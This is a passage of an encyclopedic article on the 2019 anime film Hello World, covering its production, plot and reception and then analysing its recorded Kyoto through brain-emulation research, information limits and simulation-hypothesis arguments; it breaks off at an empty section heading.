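# Hello World (2019 anime film): a recorded Kyoto, its nested simulations and the people inside them

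## The film, its makers and its story

*Hello World* is a 2019 Japanese animated science fiction film, a school romance in which a boy in Kyoto learns that the city around him is a recording stored in a computer. Tomohiko Itō directed it, the novelist Mado Nozaki wrote the screenplay, the studio Graphinica animated it and Toho distributed it. It runs for 98 minutes. It premiered in Kyoto on September 11 and opened across Japan on September 20. The story moves between Kyoto in 2027 and Kyoto in 2037, and the computer, called Alltale, connects the two.

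The title comes from programming. "Hello world" is the line of text that textbooks tell learners to put on the screen with their first program, as Matt Schley explains in his review for The Japan Times. The Prickle's *HELLO WORLD [ハロー・ワールド] (2019)* reads the title as an allusion to collected data growing so detailed that it becomes an intelligence of its own.

### Production

The project dates to about 2015, when the producer Katsuhiro Takei, who also worked on the hit animated film *Your Name*, wanted to make a science fiction film with Itō using computer graphics. Itō had said in a web interview at the end of 2014 that he would like to try a 3D film, and a producer at Toho who saw the interview contacted him. Finding a studio was difficult because few in Japan could then produce a whole feature in 3D.

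According to the festival profile in Nippon Connection's *Hello World*, Itō began at the studio Madhouse and directed the television series *Sword Art Online* (2012), about players stuck inside a virtual-reality game, and *Erased* (2016). Kim Morrissy's *Hello World*, a review for Anime News Network, compares the film to *Sword Art Online* for its virtual worlds and to *Erased* for its hero, who tries to redo the past and save a girl. Itō's only earlier feature belonged to the *Sword Art Online* franchise, so this was his first film from an original story. When the film was announced in December 2018, he called it "a film that I must make, now", as Egan Loo reported in *Sword Art Online Director Makes Sci-Fi Romance Anime Film 'Hello World'*. Yukiko Horiguchi, who had drawn the characters of the school comedy *K-ON!*, designed this film's characters.

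Nozaki was already known for high-concept science fiction, chiefly the novel series *Babylon* and the television series *KADO: The Right Answer*. In *Hello World*, an essay for the film's British distributor, the anime historian Jonathan Clements (2023) describes a mock interview that Nozaki gave the magazine Animage shortly before the release, in which he pretended to have jumped back a fortnight to question himself about the film's success. Nozaki credited Itō and Takei with planning meetings so thorough that by the time he started writing "the skeleton was all there", and he never had to wonder what came next. He also said that the team had begun with the idea of three selves in different timelines. The film shows only two Naomis for most of its length, so the third is presumably the man who wakes in the last scene.

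Itō wanted three things from the film: a drama between a present and a future self, an appealing heroine, and a convincing picture of an electronic world. The unusual animation serves the third aim. Graphinica built most of the film as 3D computer models and rendered them with the flat colours and drawn outlines of traditional animation, so that the images look painted on celluloid sheets, or cels. "It's 3D but it isn't," Itō said in an interview with the website Akiba Soken, which Clements quotes. He reasoned that he could not compete with American studios at their own kind of computer animation, and that this "cel look" might give Japanese work a place of its own.

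In practice, the film combined 2D and 3D work. A separate studio, Bamboo, painted many of the backgrounds in 2D. Graphinica's 2D artists drew scenes that depended on facial expression, while its 3D team handled action scenes, where the camera had to move through space. According to Unity's *Highlights from Unite Tokyo 2019* (2019), the studio used Unity, software best known for video games, to make backgrounds for the scenes in which the hero dives into virtual space, and conventional rendering for the rest. Unity shows results immediately instead of after a long render. The crew also scouted Kyoto's famous sights and ordinary places such as a school roof, and interviewed high-school students there about their days.

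Graphinica's president told the journalist Ryota Fujitsu (2019), in *Anime Collaboration Project Vol. 14*, that *Hello World* was critical to the company and a turning point for it. Graphinica had started ten years earlier with 62 people from the digital department of another studio, Gonzo, and still took on a lot of subcontracted work.

### The story

The reviews, the festival listings and the Japanese film database entry JFDB's *HELLO WORLD* set the film's opening in 2027, so the visitor from ten years in the future comes from 2037. Some English summaries set the opening in 2024.

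In 2027, drones continuously survey Kyoto so that later generations can study its buildings and way of life. The data goes into Alltale, a quantum computer with supposedly unlimited memory. Naomi Katagaki is a bookish, indecisive sixteen-year-old with few friends. A three-legged crow snatches his library book, and he chases it to the Fushimi Inari shrine. In Japanese myth such a crow, a *yatagarasu*, is a sign that the gods are intervening. At the shrine, a hooded man suddenly appears, and only Naomi can see him.

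The man claims to be Naomi, ten years older, and says he has come to find his younger self a girlfriend. He soon admits that the Kyoto around them is Alltale's record of 2027, including its people, and that he entered it from outside rather than travelling through time. His avatar lets him appear there but do little. The girl is Ruri Ichigyō, a blunt, solitary classmate who sits on the library committee with Naomi. In three months the two will be a couple, and then lightning will strike her at a fireworks festival. The man wants to change the record to prevent this.

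The boy agrees and takes to calling him Sensei, "teacher". He finds Ruri alarming and protests that she is not his type, but the older Naomi has kept a diary of the original courtship, and the boy follows it step by step. The crow turns into a weapon called God's Hand, a translucent glove with which he can rewrite the recorded world and create objects whose structure is not too complex. He practises with the glove and gets to know Ruri over books, and the two develop real affection for each other.

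On the night of the festival, Naomi doesn't invite Ruri and keeps watch outside her house, which should be enough to prevent the accident. But the older Naomi's meddling has set off Alltale's automatic repair program, the homeostatic system, which removes departures from the record. The program takes the form of men in fox masks, who move Ruri and Naomi to the place where the accident happened so that it can happen again. Naomi fights them with God's Hand and finally summons a black hole, which swallows the masked men and the lightning bolt. Ruri survives, and the record no longer matches the past.

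Then the older Naomi takes back God's Hand, sends Ruri out of the recorded world and vanishes. In his own Kyoto, Ruri has been in a coma since the lightning struck her. To wake her, he needed to match her mind with a recorded copy, a process called synchronisation, and the copy had to be close enough to the state her mind had reached that night. This answers an objection that Clements raises about the first half of the film. If the older Naomi only wanted to keep Ruri from harm, he could have told the boy to stay away from her, and she would never have been waiting under a tree in a storm. He needed the romance because without it the recorded girl would not have become the Ruri he remembered.

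It probably also explains why accounts of the film disagree about her fate. In publicity, she usually dies. The publisher's blurb in Seven Seas Entertainment's *Seven Seas Licenses Hello World Light Novel and Manga* (2020) says she "is going to die from an accident", while Clements describes a life-threatening coma. JFDB and Nippon Connection both present the death as something the older Naomi tells the boy, and Nippon Connection adds that he does not share every detail of his mission. On that reading, he uses the death as a cover story to hide the coma, though in some plot summaries he mentions the coma from the start.

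The boy returns to the city alone and finds thousands of fox-masked men in it. The older Naomi, having got what he came for, has ordered a reboot, and Alltale is sorting which data to keep and which to erase. Streets shift out of place and red auroras fill the sky. The boy remembers that Ruri disappeared into a similar redness, and jumps. He wakes in an empty virtual space, where the crow tells him he isn't dead, offers to help him rescue Ruri and becomes God's Hand for him again.

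In 2037, Ruri has woken and the older Naomi is holding her when men in fox masks appear around the hospital room, coming for her. They are part of the repair program, which works only inside Alltale, so he realizes at once that the world he has always thought was real must also be a record.

The younger Naomi breaks through into the room. To get Ruri home, he has to bring her to a staircase outside the Alltale complex, where the coordinates of the two worlds line up. The older Naomi, who abducted her, now helps him. They outrun their pursuers, and Ruri passes through a portal that the younger Naomi opens with God's Hand. The masked men then turn on the two Naomis and fuse into a huge creature that is too strong for the boy. The older Naomi knows that only one Naomi can exist in this world. He thanks his younger self for letting him see Ruri smile again, wishes him happiness and gives up his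 life.

Meanwhile the data in Alltale has begun to duplicate itself, and the management centre's staff shut down the controlling system. Nothing now enforces the record, so the younger pair's Kyoto can continue as a world of its own. Naomi returns to it in tears, and he and Ruri kiss. Nobody has recorded what happens to them next. Nozaki's novel ends on the same idea, in a sentence Clements quotes: "The vast empty pages of a new world awaited his next line."

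In the short final scene, an adult Naomi wakes from a coma in a human settlement on the Moon, with an adult Ruri beside him. Her voice overlaps with the crow's, and Republic World's *Hello World ending explained* identifies the bird as her avatar. Lost in Anime's *Hello World* (2020) notes that this is the only scene in 2D animation. The change suggests that the Moon is the real world and both Kyotos are simulations, though viewers have argued for other arrangements. Clements places the scene before the closing credits, while The Cinemaholic's *Hello World Ending Explained* places it after them.

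### Related works

Nozaki's novel was published in Japan in June 2019, three months before the film's release. Paul Cuneo's English translation followed in 2021, according to the National Diet Library's catalogue entry *Hello world*. Manatsu Suzuki and Yoshihiro Sono drew a manga version, which ran from July 2019 to March 2020. The spin-off *Hello World if*, which has a novel and a second manga, applies the premise to Naomi's classmate Misuzu Kadenokōji. In the novel, according to Natively's *HELLO WORLD if*, her future self comes to her hoping to save two people. *Another World*, a three-part animated series that Nozaki wrote and Itō supervised, appeared online in September and October 2019 and follows the older Naomi from his school days. Nozaki's e-book *Into the Distance* links the still pictures shown during the film's credits into a story.

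*Another World* matters most for understanding the film. According to the Bangkok Post review *Virtual romance*, the romance in *Another World* differs slightly from the film's. A reader commenting at Lost in Anime said that the shorts restore material from the novel that the film cut, and that Ruri's motives in the last act make far more sense with them.

### Reception

The film earned about $4.4 million in Japan, where it opened in sixth place, and $21.1 million elsewhere. Most of the foreign total probably came from China, where it opened in June 2021 and earned $6.3 million in its first weekend, more than in its entire Japanese run. At the 2020 Seiun Awards, which Japanese science fiction fans vote on, the film was nominated in the dramatic presentation category and Nozaki's novel was nominated for best Japanese novel. The Sitges Film Festival in Spain nominated the film for best animated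 feature.

English-language criticism is sparse. The Rotten Tomatoes page for *Hello World* lists only two professional reviews, including Schley's for The Japan Times, which gave the film 3.5 out of 5. Most reviewers liked the romance. Morrissy found the awkwardness between Naomi and Ruri endearing and the animation strong for a 3D production, but gave the film a C+ because its world felt empty. It has only three important characters, two of whom are the same person, and its villains are faceless. To Morrissy, the explanations seemed to exist only to advance the plot. Bangkok Post made much the same complaint in a warmer review.

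The emptiness may be partly deliberate. Morrissy noticed that Kyoto looks like the real city in the first half but is reduced to its main landmarks in the second, and could not tell whether the makers had intended this. The Prickle also found the city lacking in crowds and grit, but conceded that its spotlessness suits the story up to a point. A Kyoto that exists because someone wanted to preserve its sights might well look like that, although this doesn't excuse the thin supporting cast.

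Hannah Collins was more generous in Buzz Magazine's *Hello World film review*. She thought the ending was drawn out, but she found the love story compelling and the science fiction substantial, with insight into how far people drift from their earlier selves. Lost in Anime found the film likeable but "kind of a mess", and thought its writer was better at inventing concepts than at tying them together. The Bangkok Post's critic also enjoyed it, but days later was still trying to work out whether the ending was set in another timeline or an alternative reality.

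## How Alltale records, runs and repairs Kyoto

In the story, Alltale takes in and stores a drone survey of Kyoto, runs it as a living city, lets people from outside enter and edit it, and repairs whatever they change. Most of the plot comes from the conflict between keeping the archive unchanged and running it as a city, which can't stay the same with people in it.

### Recording and running the city

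The survey is part of a project called Chronicle Kyoto. The film site Windows on Worlds describes the project's purpose as preserving the city perfectly in a digital archive, and the reviewer at Nichi-Eidomain adds that the government runs it. The survey's drones can film a girl reading by a library window, but they can't record what she remembers of the book.

Alltale then stores the data in unlimited memory. The Cinemaholic treats this as the reason the recorded people can think, because it lets the machine save history in such detail that the record becomes a world. But unlimited memory can't add anything the survey didn't record. If the survey had only filmed the streets, Alltale would contain only street footage.

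Alltale also has to run the city it has recorded. A recording has a fixed next frame, while a simulation calculates each moment from the last using rules for how things change, so it can respond to something that wasn't there the first time. The recorded Kyoto has to be a simulation, because the boy argues with a visitor who was absent from the original 2027. Clements describes a city digitised so fully that it can run as a simulation indistinguishable from the real world. Under pure playback nobody could depart from the record, so Nichi-Eidomain's reviewer can't be quite right to call everything around Naomi pre-recorded and therefore predestined. Alltale would need a complete starting state for the city, including every brain, and rules for moving it forward. After that, one changed conversation leads to others, and the calculated history diverges from the recorded one. Windows on Worlds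 notes how little the older Naomi seems to care that his interference will ruin the archive.

### Entering, editing and repairing it

An outsider enters the simulation through an avatar. Schley writes that the older Naomi has "somehow hacked his consciousness" into it, and the method remains vague. According to The Cinemaholic, he suffered several brutal injuries while trying to send himself in. Since his avatar can do little inside, he needs a partner who already lives there.

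God's Hand, a glove, lets the younger Naomi edit the recorded Kyoto, but nothing he creates may be too complex. He tends to fight with a giant book. Even the black hole he makes at the festival may not break the rule. In general relativity, mass, spin and electric charge fully describe a settled black hole, which arguably makes it simpler than an everyday object. A human brain is far more complex, which is probably why the older Naomi can't have the glove make him a new Ruri. Windows on Worlds asks why anyone would have created such superpowers, since an archive might well need a tool for correcting errors but would hardly need one for fighting.

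The homeostatic system, named after the biological process that keeps a body's temperature and chemistry steady, pushes the city back towards the record whenever the two differ. This may be why the masked men act on the night of the festival. Until then, the boy has followed a diary of the original courtship, so his behaviour has stayed fairly close to the record. When he leaves Ruri at home that night, a major recorded event fails to happen for the first time.

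The program responds crudely, moving the pair to the site of the accident without rewinding the day. This restores the outcome but leaves their conversations and memories intact. The program also fails against an edit large enough to remove both the lightning and the masked men. A flawless version would be worse for the inhabitants, because it would cancel every departure from the recording as it arose, and the city would go back to merely replaying it.

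### Synchronisation

Synchronisation works only if the recorded Ruri's mind is close to that of the comatose woman in 2037. A copy from the day the avatar arrived would have the right childhood and taste in books, but she would barely know Naomi. The injured Ruri had lived three more months and fallen in love, so the older Naomi has to wait until the recorded girl catches up.

This doesn't explain why he can't copy her from the untouched record one second before the lightning. The original romance happened without any coaching, so the record should contain exactly the girl he wants at that moment. Two guesses fit the rules. The record leads to the accident and the repair program enforces it, so he may have to free her from the recorded course of events before he can remove her. His own arrival has also disturbed the courtship, and the diary may be there to keep it on course.

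Windows on Worlds objects more broadly that he could simply alter the code instead of turning up three months early to train a teenager. The objection has some force in the case of the lightning, because deleting a storm seems easier than teaching a boy to make black holes, although the repair program would presumably put the storm back.

There is a better reply in the case of Ruri's mind. Her feelings about Naomi would be spread across her brain, because three months of talking about books would slightly change an enormous number of synapses, the junctions through which neurons pass signals to one another. To write in those changes directly, the older Naomi would have to know which synapses to alter and by how much. Letting her live through the three months produces the changes without his having to work them out. None of this really explains why the younger Naomi needs so much help with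 the romance, when the older one managed alone the first time. Windows on Worlds and Lost in Anime both suggest that the final twist may account for such oddities.

### What a drone can't see

All of this assumes that Alltale has the residents' minds to work with. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish simulation from emulation. A simulation matches what a system does, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes, at some chosen level of detail, so that it does the same things for the same reasons. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the writer's brain.

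Drone footage has the same problem. It would show how Ruri walks and what she says in public, and a good enough model might build a convincing Ruri from that. But the older Naomi has to match her with an actual brain, so a convincing Ruri isn't enough. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* describes capturing a particular brain as reading which neurons connect to which, through what synapses, and how strongly.

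The drones record the people of Kyoto while they are alive and walking about. Researchers can't collect the data for a brain model that way. They record the activity of individual neurons in a living animal. After it dies, they preserve its brain chemically, cut it into slices often just tens of nanometres thick, photograph the slices with an electron microscope and trace the wiring from one image to the next. Then they build a computer model from both kinds of data and test it, ideally in a real or simulated body.

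As of 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody had recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons simultaneously, with each neuron distinguished from the others. The best recordings covered about 80 percent of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the neurons in the worm *C. elegans*.

Wiring maps have advanced faster. In September 2026 a team led by the Janelia Research Campus published the complete central nervous system of a male fruit fly, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) calls it the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. The larval zebrafish dataset in *A connectomic resource for neural cataloguing and circuit dissection* (Petkova, Herrera and colleagues, 2025) has more cell bodies, over 180,000, and 30 million synapses, but there is no fully proofread map of the zebrafish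 brain yet. Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire* combines the wiring of one young zebrafish with recordings of its brain activity. Emulation needs both from the same animal, and researchers very rarely have them.

In mammals, the maps cover only tiny pieces of brain. A cubic millimetre of mouse brain, about the size of a grain of sand, held more than 200,000 cells and 524 million synapses, according to NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception*. Zimmer (2025) reported in The New York Times that the project produced 1.6 petabytes of data, or 1.6 million gigabytes. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre. Zanichelli and colleagues count about 16,000 neurons in it, of which people had fully checked 104.

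Cost is part of the reason. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate for mapping one whole mouse brain: $200–300 million for imaging, with 20 electron microscopes running for about five years, and another $7–21 billion for human proofreading. Zanichelli and colleagues say better AI has since brought proofreading down to roughly the cost of imaging. But a human brain has 86 billion neurons, compared with about 70 million in a mouse brain.

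A recorded map also has to be run as a simulation. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of a fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and roughly fifty million synapses, to a simulated body, and the fly walked and groomed itself. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, leaks charge over time and fires when it reaches a threshold. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) explains that the fly can't form memories because the model has no plasticity, meaning that experience doesn't change its connections. This matters more for *Hello World* than the number of neurons, because Ruri has to change her mind about a boy over three months.

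Dueweke (2025), writing for the Allen Institute, describes a bigger simulation, of a whole mouse cortex, run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. It has almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Its wiring can't be a copy of any one mouse's, because nobody has mapped a whole mouse cortex synapse by synapse.

The Stanford Digital Brain Project is perhaps the closest real counterpart to Chronicle Kyoto, as it also studies living people from the outside. Its team plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain scans from roughly 100 people over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). That is about 140 hours per person. Functional MRI, one of the project's two methods, can't pick out single neurons. The sensor on the film's drones would be a more remarkable invention than Alltale if it could read every synapse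 in passing.

### How much memory a city needs

Suppose the drones do have such a sensor. Alltale still can't have infinite memory, even as a quantum computer.

A quantum computer uses qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. Each qubit can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and a full description of *n* qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers. For 300 qubits, that is more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. But these numbers are difficult to read, because measuring a qubit gives only a 0 or a 1 and destroys the combination that was there before.

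The mathematician Alexander Holevo proved the general limit in 1973. Suppose a sender chooses message *x* with probability *p*ₓ and encodes it in the quantum state ρₓ. Whatever measurement the receiver makes, the information gained is at most

χ = S(ρ) − Σ *p*ₓ S(ρₓ)

Here ρ is the average of the states, weighted by their probabilities, and S is a quantum measure of uncertainty, in bits. For *n* qubits, S(ρ) is at most *n*, and the subtracted term is never negative, so *n* qubits yield at most *n* readable bits. Superdense coding sends two bits with one qubit, but only if the receiver already holds a second qubit entangled with it, so the two bits still require two qubits.

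Chronicle Kyoto is an archive for later generations to study, so they need a way to read it out of the machine. The inhabitants' daily lives inside it can go on without anyone doing so.

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a limit in 1981 that applies to any storage device, quantum or not. A system with energy *E* that fits inside a sphere of radius *R* can hold at most

*I* ≤ 2π*RE* / (ħ*c* ln 2) bits

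where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and *c* the speed of light. Putting in *E* = *mc*² gives about 2.6 × 10⁴³ bits for each kilogram of mass multiplied by each metre of radius. A one-tonne Alltale with a radius of one metre could therefore hold no more than 2.6 × 10⁴⁶ bits. That is far beyond any machine people know how to build, but it is finite.

A snapshot of Kyoto's minds would need much less. Gawrylewski, in *The brain, solved*, puts the human brain at some 100 trillion synapses (10¹⁴), while Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* allows up to a quadrillion (10¹⁵). Kyoto has about 1.4 million residents. With one byte per synapse:

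10¹⁴ × 1 byte × 1.4 million = 1.4 × 10²⁰ bytes, or 0.14 zettabytes

10¹⁵ × 1 byte × 1.4 million = 1.4 × 10²¹ bytes, or 1.4 zettabytes

A zettabyte is a billion terabytes. The higher figure is about 1.1 × 10²² bits, so by Holevo's limit Alltale would need at least that many qubits to store the snapshot and read it back. The one-tonne machine's ceiling is about two trillion trillion times higher.

The shakiest assumption is the single byte per connection. It is a round number that can distinguish 256 connection strengths, but it doesn't record where the connection goes. Picking one neuron out of 86 billion takes another 37 bits, or about five bytes, which raises the total to between 0.84 and 8.4 zettabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues allow 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron for simulating a mouse brain with simplified neurons. At that rate, simulating everyone in Kyoto would take 1.8 to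 3.6 zettabytes, which falls within that range. Mapping a brain takes far more storage than keeping the finished map. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 2 to 2.8 zettabytes of uncompressed images for a single human brain.

These totals leave out hormones, the chemical state of each cell, and the brain's many cells that aren't neurons. Researchers don't yet know how much of that an emulation needs. The totals also leave out bodies, buildings, weather and tourists. They cover only one instant, but the homeostatic system needs a history to compare the city with. Storing a full snapshot every second for a year would multiply the totals by about 32 million, although storing only the changes would take much less space. The largest omission may be Alltale itself, which is in the city it records and contains a Kyoto of its own.

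## How many worlds there are, and which is real

*Hello World* has three settings: the Kyoto of 2027, the Kyoto of 2037 and a settlement on the Moon. The first is certainly a recorded world, and the second almost certainly is. The Moon appears only briefly, and the main evidence that it is real is how the artists drew it.

### The evidence in each world

Nobody disputes that the 2027 city is a simulation. A boy can rewrite its objects with a glove, and its streets move during a reboot.

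The 2037 city is harder to judge because the older Naomi believes it is real. As Windows on Worlds points out, he tells the boy that he comes from "reality" and not from another time. The masked men prove him wrong, since their program works only inside an Alltale. The Alltale he works on is inside his own city, so there must be another one outside it. The younger Naomi's arrival also suggests that the city is simulated, because he is data, yet he appears in the hospital with a solid body and a glove that still works.

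There are two weaker hints. The first is the bare settings that Morrissy noticed in the second half, which would fit a simulation run with less computing power, but also a tight production schedule. The second is the episode titles of *Another World*, the spin-off about the older Naomi's life. *Hello World Film Gets Spinoff Anime Another World* (Mateo, 2019) lists them as "Record 2027", "Record 2032" and "Record 2036", which applies the word "record" to years that he lived through and took to be real.

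On the Moon, Naomi wakes with an adult Ruri and the Alltale crew around him. Nobody edits anything and no masked men appear. Lost in Anime and The Cinemaholic both treat the switch to 2D drawing as the sign that this world is real. It is a good sign, since the makers presumably chose it for a reason, but the contrast isn't absolute because Graphinica's artists also drew some of the expressive Kyoto scenes by hand. The drawing style shows that the Moon differs from the two Kyotos, but it can't rule out that the Moon is simulated too. The absence of masked men proves little, because they come only when something departs from a record. The older Naomi met none in what he thought was the real world until the day Ruri woke.

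### Who was in the coma

In the reading that fits best, the Moon base is real and the older Naomi is a patient there. Ruri enters the record through the crow to revive him, just as he entered it through an avatar to revive her. This explains why the crow's voice becomes hers, why the crow helps the boy after the older Naomi has abandoned him, and why the film ends at a bedside. It may also explain the older Naomi's sacrifice. Synchronisation needs a recorded mind that matches the patient's. The recorded Naomi had abducted a girl from her own world, and his mind may not have matched that of the Naomi Ruri was trying to wake until he gave himself up for the girl.

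How Naomi fell into a coma is less clear. The Cinemaholic suggests that he either entered the simulation and couldn't log out or injured himself while trying to get in. It ties the injury theory to the assumption that 2037 is real, which the masked men rule out, but the theory doesn't need that assumption. If Naomi hurt himself this way in the outside world, a record of his life would include the injuries. Republic World reports a Reddit user's theory that Naomi fell into a coma in exchange for Ruri's waking, but nothing in the film's account of synchronisation requires such a trade.

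Viewers seldom mention that, on this reading, the film doesn't show how Ruri recovered. The masked men come for her when she wakes in 2037, so in the history they are protecting, she presumably didn't wake that day, or didn't wake with a mind taken from another Kyoto. Yet she is awake and well on the Moon, so she must have recovered later or by some other method.

Lost in Anime proposes that lightning originally struck Naomi, and that Ruri and her colleagues built the whole simulation to give him a past to wake up with. This gives Alltale a clear purpose, but the reviewer admits that it doesn't explain why a man injured in Kyoto is lying in a coma on the Moon. A bigger problem is that the repair program moves the pair to the site of the accident so that lightning can strike Ruri, when a faithful record of Naomi's accident would have put him under the tree. The theory could still hold if the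 people on the Moon rewrote the record before running it, but the masked men would then be defending a false version of events.

Windows on Worlds suggests that the plot's contradictions may come from human memory and trauma. If the worlds consist partly of what Naomi remembers, that would help explain why a city shrinks to its landmarks and a bookish teenager gets superpowers. It is less clear why a program would enforce those memories so strictly.

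The Moon could also be another record. Nothing on screen rules this out, and an inhabitant's confidence that their world is real is weak evidence, because the older Naomi was just as confident about his. But a fourth world wouldn't explain anything that three leave unexplained, and Nozaki's remark about planning "three selves" suggests that he stopped at three.

The related works clarify the characters' motives more than the number of worlds. The commenter at Lost in Anime who found Ruri's motives clearer after *Another World* mainly credits the first short, and says that the film hints at the same material through her fear of heights. She evidently overcame some difficulty to reach the Moon for Naomi despite that fear. The other two shorts deal more with Naomi and the Alltale staff. The novel ends with a sentence about the empty pages of a new world, which points to the future but leaves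 open which world is real. According to Clements, the e-book *Into the Distance* covers what the characters did later.

### How a shutdown could free a city

When the staff in 2037 shut Alltale down, the younger pair's Kyoto carries on without a record to follow. Taken literally, this is backwards, because a simulated city needs a computer to work out each next moment and should stop when the computer does.

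The simplest explanation is that the staff stop only the controlling system. One part of Alltale calculates what happens next in the city, and another compares the result with the record and corrects it. Stopping the second part would remove the masked men and leave the city intact, just as a computer user can stop a program that keeps restoring old files without stopping anything else. The duplicating data may also matter, if it produces a second Kyoto that can change while the first remains an archive.

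If the staff really do cut the power, the outer machine would have to run the 2027 city directly. Somebody outside would need to arrange this, and The Cinemaholic suggests that the adult Ruri may have changed the code to give the young couple their ending. A pause would not harm the inhabitants, who would notice nothing if someone saved the city's state and resumed it later. Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) imagines a simulated world that continues after its computer has stopped for good, but *Hello World* does not propose this.

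Under any of the ordinary explanations, the pair are free of the record but still depend on a machine. If the Moon is real, a power cut there could end both Kyotos. The film also leaves behind everyone else in the Kyoto of 2037, whose lives presumably go on after the older Naomi's death.

### The odds of being in a record

The older Naomi might have suspected something sooner. In *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what he calls ancestor simulations, in which an advanced civilisation simulates its own past in enough detail for the people in it to be conscious. Alltale does this for one city. Bostrom argues that at least one of these statements is true:

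1. Almost all civilisations at our level die out before they can run ancestor simulations.
2. Almost none of the civilisations that could run them choose to.
3. We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

The reasoning is a matter of counting. Let *f* be the fraction of civilisations that become able to run ancestor simulations, and *N* the average number that each of those goes on to run. Suppose that every history, simulated or not, contains *H* people. For each original civilisation there are then, on average, *H* unsimulated people and *fNH* simulated ones. *H* cancels, and the fraction of people who are simulated is

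*fNH* / (*fNH* + *H*) = *fN* / (*fN* + 1)

If one civilisation in a hundred gets that far and each of those runs a thousand simulations, *fN* is 10 and the fraction is 10/11, or 91 percent. The fraction is close to zero only if *f* or *N* is tiny, and these two cases are the first two alternatives.

If the Moon is real, the film has one unsimulated history and two simulated ones. The only original civilisation succeeded, so *f* = 1. It is responsible for two simulated histories, counting the one inside the other, so *N* = 2 and the fraction of histories that are simulated is 2/3. A Naomi who knew this, but had no evidence about which history was his, should think he is probably simulated.

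*Algorithmic idealism* (2024) lists the assumptions behind such arguments, including that conscious minds can be simulated, that technological progress won't stop soon, and that many advanced civilisations survive and want to run simulations. In the film, the equivalent of all these assumptions is true of its one civilisation. Even so, there are several objections to deriving odds from a count of people.

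The share of people who are simulated depends on whom one counts. Each recorded world holds a city of about 1.4 million people, while the original world presumably holds some eight billion. Across the three worlds, two in three Kyoto residents are simulated, but only about one in 2,900 people overall. Bostrom's formula gives 2/3 only because it assumes equal populations. He and Marcin Kulczycki published a patch in 2011 after accepting that large differences in population could invalidate the original mathematics.

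The older Naomi also has evidence about where he is. He knows that it is 2037 and that his Alltale is running 2027, so he can't be the boy in his own machine. But he should conclude from the machine that such records are possible, and that somebody may have made one of his year too. Scientific American's *Do We Live in a Simulation?* puts the odds that we do at about 50–50 in its headline. The figure comes from the astronomer David Kipping, who gave equal weight to a universe in which nobody ever runs such simulations and one in which somebody does. A person who works on a running Alltale can rule out the first option, which raises the odds that he is in a simulation to well above half.

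*Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) replaces counting with a measure of simplicity. A hypothesis is more probable if a shorter program can describe the universe and pick out a given person's mental states. To pick out a recorded Naomi, the program must find Alltale in the physical world and decode its data. If the instructions for doing so are long, two recorded Naomis may carry less weight than one living Naomi.

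Direct evidence can outweigh all of these calculations. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to detect other intelligences, suggests that a simulated universe might show the limits of a finite grid, rounding errors in its physical laws, or shortcuts that save computing power. Once the older Naomi sees his own repair program walk into a hospital, the probability that his world is simulated is far higher than 2/3.

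Bostrom also anticipated nested worlds like the film's. A simulated civilisation might build computers and run simulations of its own, so people who create ancestor simulations should suspect that they are simulated, and that their simulators are too. He thought there might be many levels, but noted one reason for doubt. The computer at the bottom has to supply the computing power for every level above it, so its owners might end a simulation when the people inside were about to start their own.

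### A machine that holds its own world

Suppose Alltale has *n* bits of memory. Its world contains those *n* bits and at least one more, such as whether a lamp in the next room is on. The memory can be in 2ⁿ states and the world in at least 2ⁿ⁺¹, so at least two states of the world must share the same record. No finite machine can therefore store an exact record of every possible state of a world that contains the machine and anything else.

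An infinite memory can avoid this problem. The first cell records the state of the lamp, and each later cell copies the one before it. If the lamp is on, the memory reads 1, 1, 1, 1 without end, and everything from the second cell onwards is a complete copy of the memory. A longer description of the outside world can be stored in the same way, by repeating it endlessly.

The film doesn't need an infinite machine. The outer Alltale could be finite if the Alltale in 2037 were smaller, and that smaller machine could hold a Kyoto with an even smaller Alltale. But then the older Naomi's colleagues would be wrong to think their memory is unlimited. They might never find out if the outer machine supplied more whenever they needed it.

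Expandable memory of this kind is also part of a proof by the physicist David Wolpert. Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, asks whether a universe could contain a computer that simulates the whole universe, including the computer. He makes two assumptions. A computer program must be able to calculate how the universe changes, and the universe must contain a computer that can run any program. The simulating computer then needs a program *n* that satisfies

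*T*ₙ(*w*) = *g*(Δ*t*, *w*, *n*)

Here *w* is the starting state of everything outside the computer. The left side is the program's output when given *w*. The right side is the state of the entire universe after a time Δ*t*, if the computer started with that same program. Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem, a standard result in computer science, guarantees that a suitable program exists, even though *n* is on both sides and the program seems to need a full description of itself before anyone has written it. The theorem also explains why a program can print its own source code without looking it up.

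In Wolpert's example, someone loads a description of the surroundings into a laptop, isolates the laptop and lets it run. It eventually computes the state of everything, itself included, at a chosen moment, but only after that moment has passed. By then its memory may have grown enough to hold a description of its earlier, smaller self. This is why the proof doesn't conflict with the counting argument about a fixed memory. The proof does weaken the argument in *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022), which concluded that nobody could simulate a universe from inside because the simulations would nest without end.

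Wolpert also objects to the odds above, because there are infinitely many possible universes of the kind he studies and they can't all have the same probability. Probabilities must add up to one, but infinitely many equal ones would add up to either zero or infinity. Counting works for the film because it has only three worlds.

### The dispute over physical limits

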